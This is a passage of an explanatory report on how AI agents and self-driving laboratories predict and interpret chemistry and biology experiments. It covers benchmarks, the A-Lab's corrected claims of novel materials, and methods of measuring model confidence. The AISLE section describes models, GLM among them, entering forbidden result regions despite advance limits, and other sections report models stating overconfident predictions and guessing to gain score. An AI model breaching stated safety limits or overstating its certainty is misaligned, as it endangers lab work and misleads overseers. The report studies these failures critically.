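| B | 20% | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
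| C | 45% | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 80% | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

When there are no ties, the correlation for n items is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 6) / (4 × 15) = 0.4

The agent puts four of the six possible pairs in the right order. But a chemist who tries its top choice first gets a 20% yield, even though another ligand on the list gives 80%. Luck also plays a large part with so few items, since 9 of the 24 possible orders score 0.4 or better.

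The agents' median score over all the scored runs on the public tasks was 0.4, and the median run put 64% of pairs in the right order, against 50% for a coin flip. After an adjustment for which tasks each configuration completed, average scores ranged from 0.227 for Qwen3.8-Max to 0.478 for Claude Opus 5.5, which completed only 44 of the 100 tasks because a safety filter stopped the rest. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.431 at its medium reasoning setting. Each configuration did clearly better than chance on only a third to a half of its tasks.

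Everyday laboratory questions may be somewhat easier than these tasks. Tu and colleagues avoided series in which the result simply rises or falls with one variable, such as concentration, because an agent could score well by extending the trend. When choosing most of the public tasks, they also judged difficulty by GPT-6 Astra's scores in a pilot. They did not use model scores to choose the 16 unpublished tasks, but the results on those were similar. The eleven configurations that completed at least nine of the unpublished tasks averaged between 0.206 and 0.405.

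### The same solutions, two different properties

Two of the unpublished tasks show how hard it is to guess in advance where an agent will fail. The laboratory dissolved the same lithium salt in a series of solvents and measured each solution's conductivity and its electrochemical window, the range of voltages it can withstand without reacting. Every configuration scored between 0.89 and 0.95 on conductivity, but scores on the window ranged from −0.55 to 0.07, so most agents did no better than random on the window and some did much worse.

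A chemist who had checked the agent's conductivity rankings and found them nearly perfect would have had good reason to trust its predictions of the window too. But that past success would have been misleading, because the window was harder to predict even though the solvents were just as familiar.

The agents did not warn about such failures reliably either. In 63 reports on the public tasks, the agent stated the rank correlation it expected to achieve. These expectations were too high by 0.20 on average and were almost unrelated to the results (rank correlation 0.13). The agents chose whether to give a figure, so these reports may not represent the rest. But they come from 2026 models that had hours to examine their own work, and they suggest that newer models still have the problem reported in *SciPredict*.

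Tu and colleagues suggest a plausible reason. To estimate their uncertainty, agents typically varied the assumptions within a calculation and checked how much the ranking changed. If they had calculated the wrong quantity, the ranking could be stable and still be wrong. One agent compared six candidate rankings of a set of cycloaddition reactions, and all six put the four colder conditions ahead of the four at 30 °C. The condition with the highest measured yield was one of those at 30 °C, so repeating the calculation would never have ranked it first.

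The study had no expert panel, so nobody knows whether an electrochemist would have recognised the window as the harder property to predict.

### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

Agreement between models is reassuring only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two models each pick the better of two ligands 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, they both pick the right one in 49% of cases and both pick the wrong one in 9%, so an answer they agree on is right 84% of the time. If the second model makes exactly the same errors as the first, an answer they agree on is right only 70% of the time, the same as one model's answer alone.

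The agents in *Science Prediction Universe* were much closer to the second case than a chemist would want. On an average task, the rankings from two configurations had a correlation of 0.52 with each other but only 0.33 with the measurements. If each ranking combined the true order with the agent's own independent mistakes, two agents that each correlate at 0.33 with the measurements would correlate with each other at about 0.33 × 0.33, or 0.11. Differences in task difficulty raise the expected figure slightly, but nowhere near 0.52. Most of the agreement must therefore come from something other than the measured result. Noisy measurements could explain part of the gap, although the researchers tried to leave out groups of experiments whose results were too close to tell apart.

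The agents share a tendency to predict simple trends. When experiments differed in temperature, concentration or composition, a quarter of the submitted rankings followed that variable almost perfectly, compared with 11% of the measured ones. In one task, agents ranked a strain sensor's response at four temperatures. Ten of the thirteen configurations predicted that the response would rise or fall steadily with temperature, but the measured order was nearly unrelated to temperature. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.978 on this task by modelling the contacts between grains in the sensor's film, but described its confidence as low in its report.

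On a task about cancer, eleven agent configurations agreed almost completely with one another (0.90), but their agreement with the measurements averaged only 0.27. A chemist who saw eleven near-identical rankings would probably have stopped looking for other evidence. The agents agreed with each other more than with the measurements on 81 of the 100 public tasks. This is a stronger warning than the shared mistakes that Song and colleagues found on questions about metal–organic frameworks, because an error in the answer key could not explain the pattern across so many tasks.

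Agreement is still somewhat informative, since tasks on which the agents agreed more tended to have higher scores (rank correlation 0.56). Averaging the rankings from all the configurations scored 0.081 higher than the average single submission because mistakes that differ between agents partly cancel out, but averaging cannot remove a mistake they all make. Disagreement is a more useful signal than agreement, because when two agents submit opposite orders, at least one of them must be wrong.

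### More computation did not help

Running an agent for longer did not make its predictions detectably better. The clearest comparison is between GPT-6 Astra's medium and maximum reasoning settings on the same 100 tasks. At the maximum setting, it took a median of 4.8 times as long and cost about $66 per task instead of $10. Its average score was slightly lower, 0.409 against 0.431, and the data rule out all but a very small benefit from the longer runs.

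The agents spent most of the additional time revising rankings that were already as good as they would get. At the maximum setting, GPT-6 Astra usually had a complete ranking about a quarter of the way through, and its later changes improved the ranking no more often than they worsened it. The same was true of revisions across all configurations. In one case, the agent moved an additive up its ranking after calculating an alternative reaction path, and its score fell from 0.818 to 0.747.

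However, the choice of what to calculate could matter a great deal. All thirteen configurations ran quantum-chemical calculations to rank eight boron compounds by how efficiently they fluoresce. A molecule that has absorbed light can emit it again or lose the energy in other ways, so its efficiency depends on the relative rates of the two. The five runs that ranked the compounds by how they lose energy without emitting light scored between 0.55 and 0.88. Four that ranked mainly by the strength of the light-emitting step scored between −0.50 and 0.17, although both groups used serious methods and spent hours on them.

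A scientist should therefore ask which quantity the agent ranked by, and whether that quantity controls what the experiment will measure, rather than take a long run or an elaborate simulation as a sign that the prediction is reliable. A chemist may be able to answer this quickly, even without being able to do the calculation.

### A model that could rank its own chances

The evidence from mathematics is more encouraging. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model that predates GPT-6 Astra, on geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study shapes. The model had to list 100 open conjectures that it estimated it had at least an even chance of solving, and give a probability for each. It then spent almost three weeks trying to solve them, using literature search, numerical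 calculation and several copies of itself working in parallel.

The researchers removed 13 problems, mostly because somebody had already solved them or because the question was faulty. The model had estimated its chance of solving each of the remaining 87 problems at 62% on average. It solved nine, or 10%, with proofs that a computer checked.

| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
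|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 53% | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62% | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72% | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 83% | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0% |

These numbers are very poor as probabilities. The expected calibration error was 0.513, far worse than the 0.08 in the invented example of suggested reaction conditions. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for solved, 0 for not), was 0.351. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

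But the model's ranking of the problems was useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave a probability of 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only a few problems would have done well to start with the ones the model rated highest. Dividing every stated probability by six would have brought the average close to the actual success rate.

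With only nine successes, though, the AUROC is uncertain by roughly 0.2 in either direction, so the true value could be close to chance. Five of the nine came from two groups of closely related problems, so the nine are not independent. The model also listed only problems that it rated at 50% or higher, so the study cannot show whether the model would have recognised hopeless ones.

If the ranking ability is real, it may come from the kind of work. A model that considers a conjecture can often see the beginning of a proof, and Khaitan and colleagues report that the high forecasts often reflected mathematical structure that the model went on to use. Its typical mistake was to assume that the rest of a proof would follow from a plausible first step. The first steps of a yield prediction are much less informative, because an agent can correctly calculate a quantity that has little to do with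 the yield and find that out only when somebody runs the reaction.

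## What errors have been reported in autonomous laboratories?

When an assistant predicts a yield, a chemist can check the prediction by running the reaction. In an autonomous, or self-driving, laboratory, software also interprets the result. A wrong interpretation can then be mistaken for a confirmed result, and the next experiment may be based on it.

Researchers have described four main kinds of error in autonomous laboratories: the software misreads the evidence, misses or misinterprets a change in the equipment, presents a known result as new, or builds on an earlier mistake. The best-documented case is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, where the errors were mostly misread evidence and known results presented as new.

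### How the A-Lab worked

The A-Lab makes inorganic powders, mostly oxides and phosphates, by mixing other powders and heating them. Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder led the team that built it, with collaborators at Google DeepMind. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 of the 58 novel compounds it attempted over 17 days of continuous operation.

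The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal structures. According to the current text of the paper, since retitled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, the team started with entries marked "theoretical", meaning they were not in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a large catalogue of known crystals. The team kept compounds that calculations predicted to be stable or very nearly so, then dropped any composition that appeared in a standard handbook or in a collection of recipes that software had extracted from more than 24,000 papers. That left 432 candidates, of which 146 should survive in air, and the team chose the ones with readily available ingredients.

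The A-Lab planned its syntheses by analogy, much as a chemist would. One model searched 33,343 published procedures for the materials most similar to the target and generated up to five recipes from their starting powders. A second model predicted a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and took an eight-minute X-ray scan. If the target made up no more than half of the product, another program identified which pairs of ingredients had reacted and proposed a route that avoided the unhelpful reactions.

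Most of the successes came from recipes based on similar materials, and these recipes worked more often when the similarity was high. Extrapolating from a closely related material was therefore a reasonable way to start, although well over half of the recipes failed.

The hardest step was identifying what the furnace had produced. A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at angles that depend on the spacing of its atoms, so each compound gives its own pattern of peaks, and a mixture gives overlapping patterns. The A-Lab had no measured patterns for its targets, so the team simulated them from the computed structures. A neural network then compared each scan with simulated patterns for the target and for known compounds that share its elements. The network analysed each scan 100 times, each time with a random half of its connections switched off, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave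 the same answer.

Another program checked the answer by Rietveld refinement. It calculated the pattern the proposed mixture should produce, then adjusted the atomic spacing, the amount of each compound and other details until the calculated pattern matched the measured one as closely as possible.

The network's confidence has the same weakness as agreement among language models. All 100 runs rely on the same simulated training patterns, so they can easily give the same wrong answer when two crystals have nearly the same pattern or when the right crystal is not among the options.

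### The four shortfalls

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, criticised the paper on X soon after it appeared, then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University on a full analysis. That analysis, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), covers the original 41 compounds and two more that the A-Lab team had made with human help. In seven of the 43, the target made up less than half of the product. The critics found at least one of four shortfalls in 35 of the other 36, and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

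| Shortfall | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one too badly to prove anything | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit is not the one that the database predicted | 8 |
| The predicted crystal has its metal atoms in a regular order, but there is no evidence of that order and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The identification is correct, but the compound was already in the ICSD | 3 |

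Mg₃NiO₄ is the clearest example of the most common shortfall. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel occupy separate fixed positions, whereas in the ordinary mixed oxide, which chemists have studied for many years, they share the same positions at random. The predicted crystal should give an extra peak at about 21.1°, but the A-Lab's scan did not have one.

The atomic spacing points the same way. In a random mixture of two similar oxides, the spacing usually lies between those of the pure oxides, in proportion to the composition. The repeating unit is 4.2140 ångströms wide in magnesium oxide and 4.1718 in nickel oxide, and the team's structure file gave 4.2031 for the sample. The share of magnesium among the metal atoms should therefore be:

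(4.2031 − 4.1718) / (4.2140 − 4.1718) ≈ 0.74

That is very close to the three quarters in the recipe, so the powder was almost certainly the familiar mixed oxide. The team had fitted the scan with a disordered structure, which is why this compound also has the second shortfall.

In other cases, X-rays can hardly distinguish order from disorder. Tin and antimony atoms have 50 and 51 electrons and scatter X-rays almost equally, so the pattern looks much the same whether they alternate regularly or sit at random. The A-Lab claimed to have made five related lead–antimony oxides, one of them containing tin. Chemists had described disordered versions of these oxides in the 1980s. A higher confidence score from the same scan would not have helped with the tin compound, because the scan contained almost no information about whether its tin and antimony atoms were ordered.

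Leeman and colleagues also objected to the way the A-Lab tested its conclusions. To claim a new compound, a chemist has to show that it explains the diffraction pattern better than known compounds made from the same ingredients. For KMn₃O₆, the A-Lab's fit missed some major peaks, while a known compound, K₀.₃MnO₂, reproduced the main ones. Chemists knew that K₀.₃MnO₂ forms when potassium permanganate decomposes above 800 °C, and the A-Lab had heated its sample to 1,000 °C. A solid-state chemist might have suspected the known compound from the recipe alone.

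The critics had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, which lost some quality, and they did not present their own fits as definitive. But they needed only to show that known compounds explained the data at least as well. In an interview with Chemistry World (2024), Palgrave described the automated refinement as "completely novice human level".

### Ceder's reply and the correction

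Ceder replied to Palgrave's first criticisms on LinkedIn in December 2023. Chemistry World reported that Ceder provided more data to support the claim that the A-Lab had made the compounds, but accepted that a person could do a better refinement. Ceder wrote that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve, rather than what a human could do outside it.

This is a fair defence of the experiment as a test of automation, but it does little to justify the word "novel", because whether a compound is new does not depend on who analysed it.

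The journal published a correction in January 2026, more than two years after the paper. In the *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also re-analysed the scans for the remaining 40 reported successes by hand, confirming 36 and classing four as inconclusive because X-ray data alone could not distinguish the target from other known compounds. Reviewers examined the new analysis.

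| | Original paper | Corrected paper |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Targets made | 41 (71%) | 36 (63%) |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |
| Earlier reports | None known for 52 of the 58 targets | The same or closely related compositions reported for many targets |
| End of the title | "novel materials" | "inorganic materials" |

The 36 confirmed compounds differ from the 36 that the critics examined. The critics' set included the two made with human help and excluded the seven whose samples contained little of the target compound.

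Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as success. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces an ordered or partly disordered version of the target. The mixed magnesium–nickel oxide meets that definition, but the critics count it as a known material under a new name.

The critics were right that the paper had not shown 41 new materials, and the team has withdrawn that claim. They were also right that somebody should have checked the automated analysis, because four of its 40 identifications turned out to be inconclusive. The corrected paper adds that many samples contained prominent by-products and that the software may not identify mixtures conclusively.

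The team was right about the narrower claim that a mostly unattended laboratory made most of the compositions it attempted and that its software usually recognised them, if disordered versions count. In the manual re-analysis, the researchers also tried to fit each scan with known compounds other than the target, the test the critics had asked for. The figure of 36 out of 40 is therefore better evidence than the original 41, although it comes from the team that built the laboratory.

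### Where a flag or a person would have helped

The A-Lab already had a rule that people should analyse a scan by hand when the automated refinement fitted it poorly. That rule can help catch a strange pattern but not a good fit to the wrong crystal. It seems to have worked badly even for poor fits, since critics found many of them in the published results.

A better rule would have sent a sample to a chemist whenever a known compound, ordered or disordered, had nearly the same composition and atomic spacing as the target. The critics counted known disordered versions of 24 of the 36 compounds, so this rule would have flagged about two thirds of them. The chemist could then have chosen a different measurement or reported that the scan was inconclusive.

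The same search would have prevented most of the overclaiming. The Materials Project contains only ordered structures, because the usual calculations can't represent an atomic position that is part magnesium and part nickel. Many known disordered compounds are also missing from the ICSD. A compound absent from both databases therefore looked undiscovered, when it might only have been hard to represent in the training data. Labeling such a compound "new to this platform" would have been accurate from the beginning and taken no extra work.

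A person comparing samples might also have noticed a problem. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that many scans from supposedly different products were identical. The A-Lab trained a separate network for each target, so its software apparently had no step for comparing scans of different products.

People could also help with the syntheses. Of the 17 targets that the A-Lab failed to make, 11 involved slow reactions. Chemists often deal with these by regrinding the powder and heating it for longer, but the A-Lab's planning software did not have that option. When the researchers reground the products themselves and heated them to higher temperatures, they obtained two more targets. This fits King's observation that self-driving laboratories usually choose from actions and measurements that people have already specified. The A-Lab could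 not have used its confidence in the next recipe, however high, to detect that the useful step was missing from its options.

### Wrong colonies and overlooked alternatives

The A-Lab read its data with specialised programs from 2023, but general-purpose models in 2026 also misread evidence. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026. Its 100 tasks use raw data from routine biology experiments, including failed experiments and ambiguous images, which rarely appear in published papers. OpenAI prepared the tasks with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes.

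According to DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news report on laboratory tests of AI, GPT-6 Astra earned an average of 66.7% of the available points at a high reasoning setting, compared with 43.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that a higher score did not mean the model could make reliable judgements in a laboratory. Its remaining weaknesses included reading images and checking control samples.

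In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to choose a bacterial colony from a gel image, in which DNA fragments of different lengths appear as separate bands. The model correctly told two band patterns apart but matched them to the wrong experiments, so it picked the wrong colony. If it had also described the bands, the description would have been accurate and would have made the wrong answer more convincing.

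In another task, the model counted colonies on a plate and got a total about 12% too high. It had missed some real colonies and counted some empty spots, so the errors partly cancelled out. For example, if a plate has 100 colonies, missing 10 and counting 22 empty spots gives a total of 112, which is off by only 12 even though the model made 32 errors. A scientist who checks only the total could therefore think the model counts colonies much more accurately than it does. Marking each counted colony on the image would make both kinds of error visible.

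*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a system can follow its protocol, take a valid measurement and reach a consistent conclusion but still overlook another explanation. The A-Lab made this error when it accepted an ordered crystal structure without ruling out the disordered one.

Good answers to written questions are weak evidence that an assistant can operate laboratory equipment. In *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet excelled at questions about materials but performed unexpectedly poorly when operating an atomic force microscope. GPT-4o's performance changed substantially after slight changes to the prompt. Both models are now old, but the mismatch between answering questions and operating the microscope is a reason to test assistants on the instruments they will use.

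### Real liquids and simulated ones

AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE), released two days after BioBasicsBench, tested whether models can carry out a series of real experiments and learn from the results. Universities in Sydney, Singapore, Lausanne and Berkeley led the project, and Ceder took part. The organisers connected seven language models to two automated laboratories. The models proposed experiments, and the equipment ran them and sent back the measurements, completing 4,079 experiments in total.

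The chemistry was simple and cheap. In the main task, a model had to mix between four and eight liquids to match a target colour, usually within 12 rounds. DeepTech深科技 reports that in Sydney only 3 of 54 runs with four liquids met the strict standard, and none of the 54 runs with eight liquids did. The true success rate with eight liquids could be as high as about 5%, but even that would be of little use to a laboratory.

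The models did far better in simulation. GPT 5.5 scored 90.74 on simulated optimisation and 16.46 on the real equipment. Real pipettes and sensors add errors that a simulation may leave out, and the models had only a few rounds to learn how each laboratory behaved. Some of the gap could also come from the strict threshold. If the equipment's noise is nearly as large as the permitted error, an expert would often miss the target too. An expert's score on the same equipment would therefore make the models' scores much easier to interpret.

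In another task, the models had to pipette a resin accurately. Their combined success rate fell from 86.9% to 32.9% as the resin became thicker. Chemists know that thick liquids cling to a pipette tip and need slower handling. The chemistry in this task was well documented, but papers rarely give the right speed for a particular resin and pipette.

Simulations are still useful for screening out bad ideas, and King recommends testing a newly generated protocol computationally before running it. But the source of the simulation matters. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests agents on experiments they design for simulated versions of real laboratories. When a language model simulated the laboratory, its results departed from the real record on 41% of requests if it had only the task description, and on 14% if it also had the raw materials. The benchmark's own simulation predicted hidden measurements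 with a median error of 2.47%. A scientist should therefore ask for evidence that a simulation matches measurements before skipping a small real test because of a good simulated result.

### A pipette that changed without warning

In some AISLE runs, the organisers introduced a pipetting error without telling the model. No training data could have included this error, so the model had to find it from the measurements. The error disturbed 20 runs, and 12 of those returned to the target.

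Gemini scored best on ordinary optimisation with real equipment but did not recover in any of its three disturbed runs. These failures show that a good optimiser can miss a fault, but three runs are too few to show that Gemini is worse at recovering than the other models. Even with a 60% chance of recovering, the average across runs, Gemini would fail all three about 6% of the time (0.4³).

Records of individual runs show that Claude retested an old recipe, got a clearly different result and correctly concluded that the system had changed. But it kept combining measurements from before the change with newer ones, and got back to the target only in the last round. Kimi also noticed inconsistent results, but attributed them to instability or noise and never recovered.

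An invented example shows why both mistakes matter. A pipette that used to deliver the full volume now delivers only 80% of it, so a model has to request 125 microlitres to get 100. A model that correctly identifies the problem but averages equal numbers of old and new measurements will estimate that the pipette delivers 90%, request 111 microlitres and get 89, which is 11% below the target. A model that dismisses the new measurements as noise will request 100 microlitres and get 80.

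Repeating a known recipe several times helps tell noise from a fault, because noise should shift the results in both directions, while a faulty pipette keeps shifting them the same way. Once the model finds a fault, it should set aside the older data or correct them. It could also stop and ask someone to inspect the equipment, if the delay would do less harm than more wasted rounds.

A technician would have found Claude's and Kimi's comments on the change useful, even though neither model handled it well. A laboratory could treat any report of an inconsistent result as a reason to check the instruments, whatever explanation the model gives.

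### A safety limit that no model fully respected

AISLE also included a safety test, which the organisers ran only in simulation. They told each model in advance which results were off limits. To pass, the model had to reach its target without once entering a forbidden region, and no model passed in any run.

The pass rate alone exaggerates how unsafe the models were, because a model that stayed within the limits but missed its target also failed. But other results show a real safety problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.53 out of 100 on simulated optimisation and only 24.98 on safety, so it was good at finding a target but not at avoiding forbidden results on the way.

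For example, in one run GLM predicted that its next recipe would give a colour difference of about 1.02, which would have kept it out of the forbidden region. The simulated result was about 1.97, which broke the limit. In the next round, GLM again predicted a safe result and again broke the limit, which ended the run.

The first violation might have been hard to avoid, but it showed that the model's predictions could be wrong by almost a full unit. GLM should then have left a margin at least that large in the next recipe, or tried a smaller change first. Instead, it used its new prediction as if the previous one had been accurate. This is harmless with coloured water, but the same error would be dangerous if the limit were a temperature above which a reaction runs out of control.

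### How small errors grow

A single misreading may ruin one experiment, but it does much more damage if later steps depend on it. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes an agent that had to dilute four dyes step by step, halving the concentration each time. The agent used the default setting for the pipette's height, so the pipette added, mixed and drew up liquid at the bottom of each well. Dense dye collected there, and each transfer carried over about 68–70% of the dye instead of 50%.

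If 69% carries over in each transfer instead of 50%, the concentration after ten transfers is 0.69¹⁰, or about 2.4% of the original, when it should be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The last samples are then about 25 times too strong, although each transfer was off by a factor of less than 1.4. Because the error is constant, the results would form a smooth curve with no outliers. To notice the error, someone has to compare the curve with the expected one or measure one of the early samples.

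The agent suspected insufficient mixing. This was close, but the height of the pipette was part of the problem, so more mixing at the bottom of the well might not have helped. The system's detailed records of each movement allowed human operators to find the cause. A fault in a later run, which an instrument reported as an unexpected error after the pipetting had finished, was easier to fix. The agent recalibrated the plate reader and completed the measurement.

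*AEGIS* (2026), which proposes a monitoring system for pipetting robots, makes the same distinction. A robot will run a valid program even if the program makes no sense for the experiment, and its log may not record that a physical step failed. In a self-driving laboratory, the corrupted data then go into the model that chooses the next experiments.

The A-Lab could have had this problem too. It stored 88 reactions between pairs of ingredients and used them to predict the results of other recipes, which allowed it to skip up to 80% of the possible experiments for some targets. If the software had misidentified a product, it could have ruled out a good recipe without trying it, and no failed experiment would have revealed the mistake. It is unknown whether this ever happened.

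Some systems now check their own work. King cites AutoLabs, a group of cooperating agents from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, as an early example of explicit error detection and self-correction in automated chemistry. Such checks can find a missing step or an inconsistent quantity in a protocol. But a check of the protocol alone can't detect dye at the bottom of a well, so someone still has to decide which physical measurements would reveal a fault.

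Errors can also spread through the literature after the laboratory has corrected them. *AEGIS* appeared in July 2026, six months after the A-Lab correction, but still gave the old figure of 41 compounds out of 58. The corrected paper's page in PubMed Central, a public archive of research articles, also has a one-sentence summary describing "41 novel compounds". An assistant that has learned from either text, or finds it in a search, could easily repeat the withdrawn claim and cite a respectable source for it.

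### Matching the check to the error

The four kinds of error need different checks, and a request for the system's confidence is a poor substitute for any of them.

| Error | Example | Why it can go unnoticed | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread evidence | A disordered oxide taken for an ordered one | The wrong explanation fits the data | Test the known alternatives, with a second kind of measurement if necessary |
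| Missed or misread change | Kimi's explanation of the pipetting fault as noise | Real measurements always vary a little | Repeat a known recipe several times |
| Overclaimed novelty | The A-Lab's "novel" compounds | The databases leave out many known materials | Have a specialist search for close relatives |
| Compounding | The dye dilutions | Each step looks normal | Measure an intermediate sample |

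Nobody knows how common these errors are. Outside chemists found the A-Lab's mistakes by refitting X-ray patterns that the team had published. The organisers of AISLE could count missed faults because they had introduced the faults themselves. Szymanski and colleagues report an average exception rate of about 3.9% across the A-Lab's stations over a year and a half, but that figure covers hardware problems that the laboratory detected, so it would not include a good fit to the wrong crystal.

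## How is a model's confidence measured and trained?

The A-Lab's software measured confidence by counting how many of 100 runs of a neural network agreed, while the ChemBench researchers asked each language model to rate its own confidence. A language model's confidence can also be measured from the probabilities it computes as it writes, or by a separate program that predicts whether its answer is right. All four measures become less reliable on unfamiliar questions, for different reasons.

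### Four signals of confidence

**Token probabilities.** If the developer releases the probabilities of the tokens (words or word fragments) in the final answer, averaging them gives a confidence score without running the model again. Models that have only learned to predict text are often well calibrated, according to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, but later training can undo this.

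Reasoning before answering also inflates a model's token probabilities. If a page of reasoning settles on XantPhos, the word "XantPhos" will have a probability close to 1 in the final answer, however weak the reasoning was. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports this inflation in a model with 7 billion parameters. On questions like those in its training, the model's token probabilities ranked correct answers above wrong ones fairly well (AUROC 0.72), but their calibration error was 0.36. On other kinds of question, the AUROC fell to 0.60.

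**Stated confidence.** The user can also ask the model how sure it is, in words or as a number, but the reply is generated text like the rest of the answer, so it may not match the model's real success rate. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to estimate their chances of being right before they answered. The average AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.73, depending on the subject. Confidence stated after answering was generally somewhat better, especially in mathematics.

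Stated confidence also seems to get worse at separating right answers from wrong ones where models know less. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) tested four models on two sets of academic questions. The AUROC of their stated confidence was 0.79–0.85 on the easier set, where they got 83–89% right, and 0.64–0.70 on the harder one, where they got 58–71% right.

**Agreement across samples.** One way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question ten times. If eight of the answers name XantPhos, the confidence in that answer is 0.8. A refinement called semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same thing. The method requires ten answers instead of one, and it suits short answers better than recipes, because somebody has to decide whether two recipes that differ only in solvent agree.

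Like the A-Lab's 100 runs, ten samples can also agree on a mistake that the model makes every time.

**A separate predictor** can learn from answers already marked right or wrong. It may be a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations and returns a probability of success. In Kale's tests on five open models, probes had a calibration error 0.17 to 0.20 lower than the models' stated confidence on factual and logical questions, and an AUROC about 0.1 higher. The activations therefore held information about likely success that the stated confidence did not reflect. But predictors that Kale trained on one subject did much worse on another.

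XConf, a predictor by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, needs no access to the model's internals. It keeps a record of the model's past tasks, stated confidence and results. For a new task, it finds the 50 most similar cases in which the model stated a similar confidence, and calculates the share in which it succeeded. The model then reads some of this record and revises its confidence, and XConf averages the revised confidence with the success rate. In 23 of 24 comparisons, XConf ranked answers at least as well as ten repeated samples did.

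A laboratory could build such a record with little extra work, because it already measures the results. The results have to come from outside the model, because a record that the model graded itself worked worse than one with no grades. If the record contains few similar cases, the estimate moves towards the model's usual success rate. For an undocumented ring, that rate would probably be too high, because it would come mostly from documented rings.

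### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Models sound too sure partly because of how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right averages 0.05 points, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues proved this for all tests of this type and examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit that could be lower than the score for a flawed answer.

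*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect with two OpenAI models and 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

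Training a model to imitate text also causes errors, and the same researchers proved that this happens even if every sentence in the text is true. For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model will state a wrong birthday at least about 20% of the time. The number of facts that appear once matters because it can be used to estimate how many never appeared at all.

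The theorem doesn't apply directly to reaction yields, because they aren't arbitrary in the way birthdays are. But a sparse literature contains many reactions that only one group has reported, and a model that has learned to guess will guess most often about those.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose the model should answer only when its chance of being right, p, is above some threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is:

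p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is zero when p equals t and positive only when p is higher. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here, which doesn't match its own formula.)

| Chance of being right | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 0.60 | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 | Abstain |
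| 0.20 | 0.20 − 0.80 × 3 = −2.20 | Abstain |

Under this rule, GPT-5-mini would have lost 46 points per 100 questions and o4-mini 210, which reverses their ranking. However, neither model had been told of any penalty when it answered.

The researchers then told four stronger models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) about the penalty. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but knowing the penalty doesn't help much if a model overestimates its chance of being right. When a wrong answer lost 3 points, all four still scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

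The scoring method also affects which safeguards developers adopt. In one experiment, the model answered each question twice and abstained if the answers conflicted. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With a stated penalty of 1 point, the same check raised its score from 0.46 to 0.55.

### The Brier score

A threshold test shows only whether the model's confidence passed the threshold. To train a model to state its chance of being right, developers need a score that it can't improve by exaggerating, which statisticians call a proper scoring rule. The usual choice is the Brier score, which Khaitan and colleagues used to judge the geometry forecasts. For an answer given with confidence c, the penalty is (c − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

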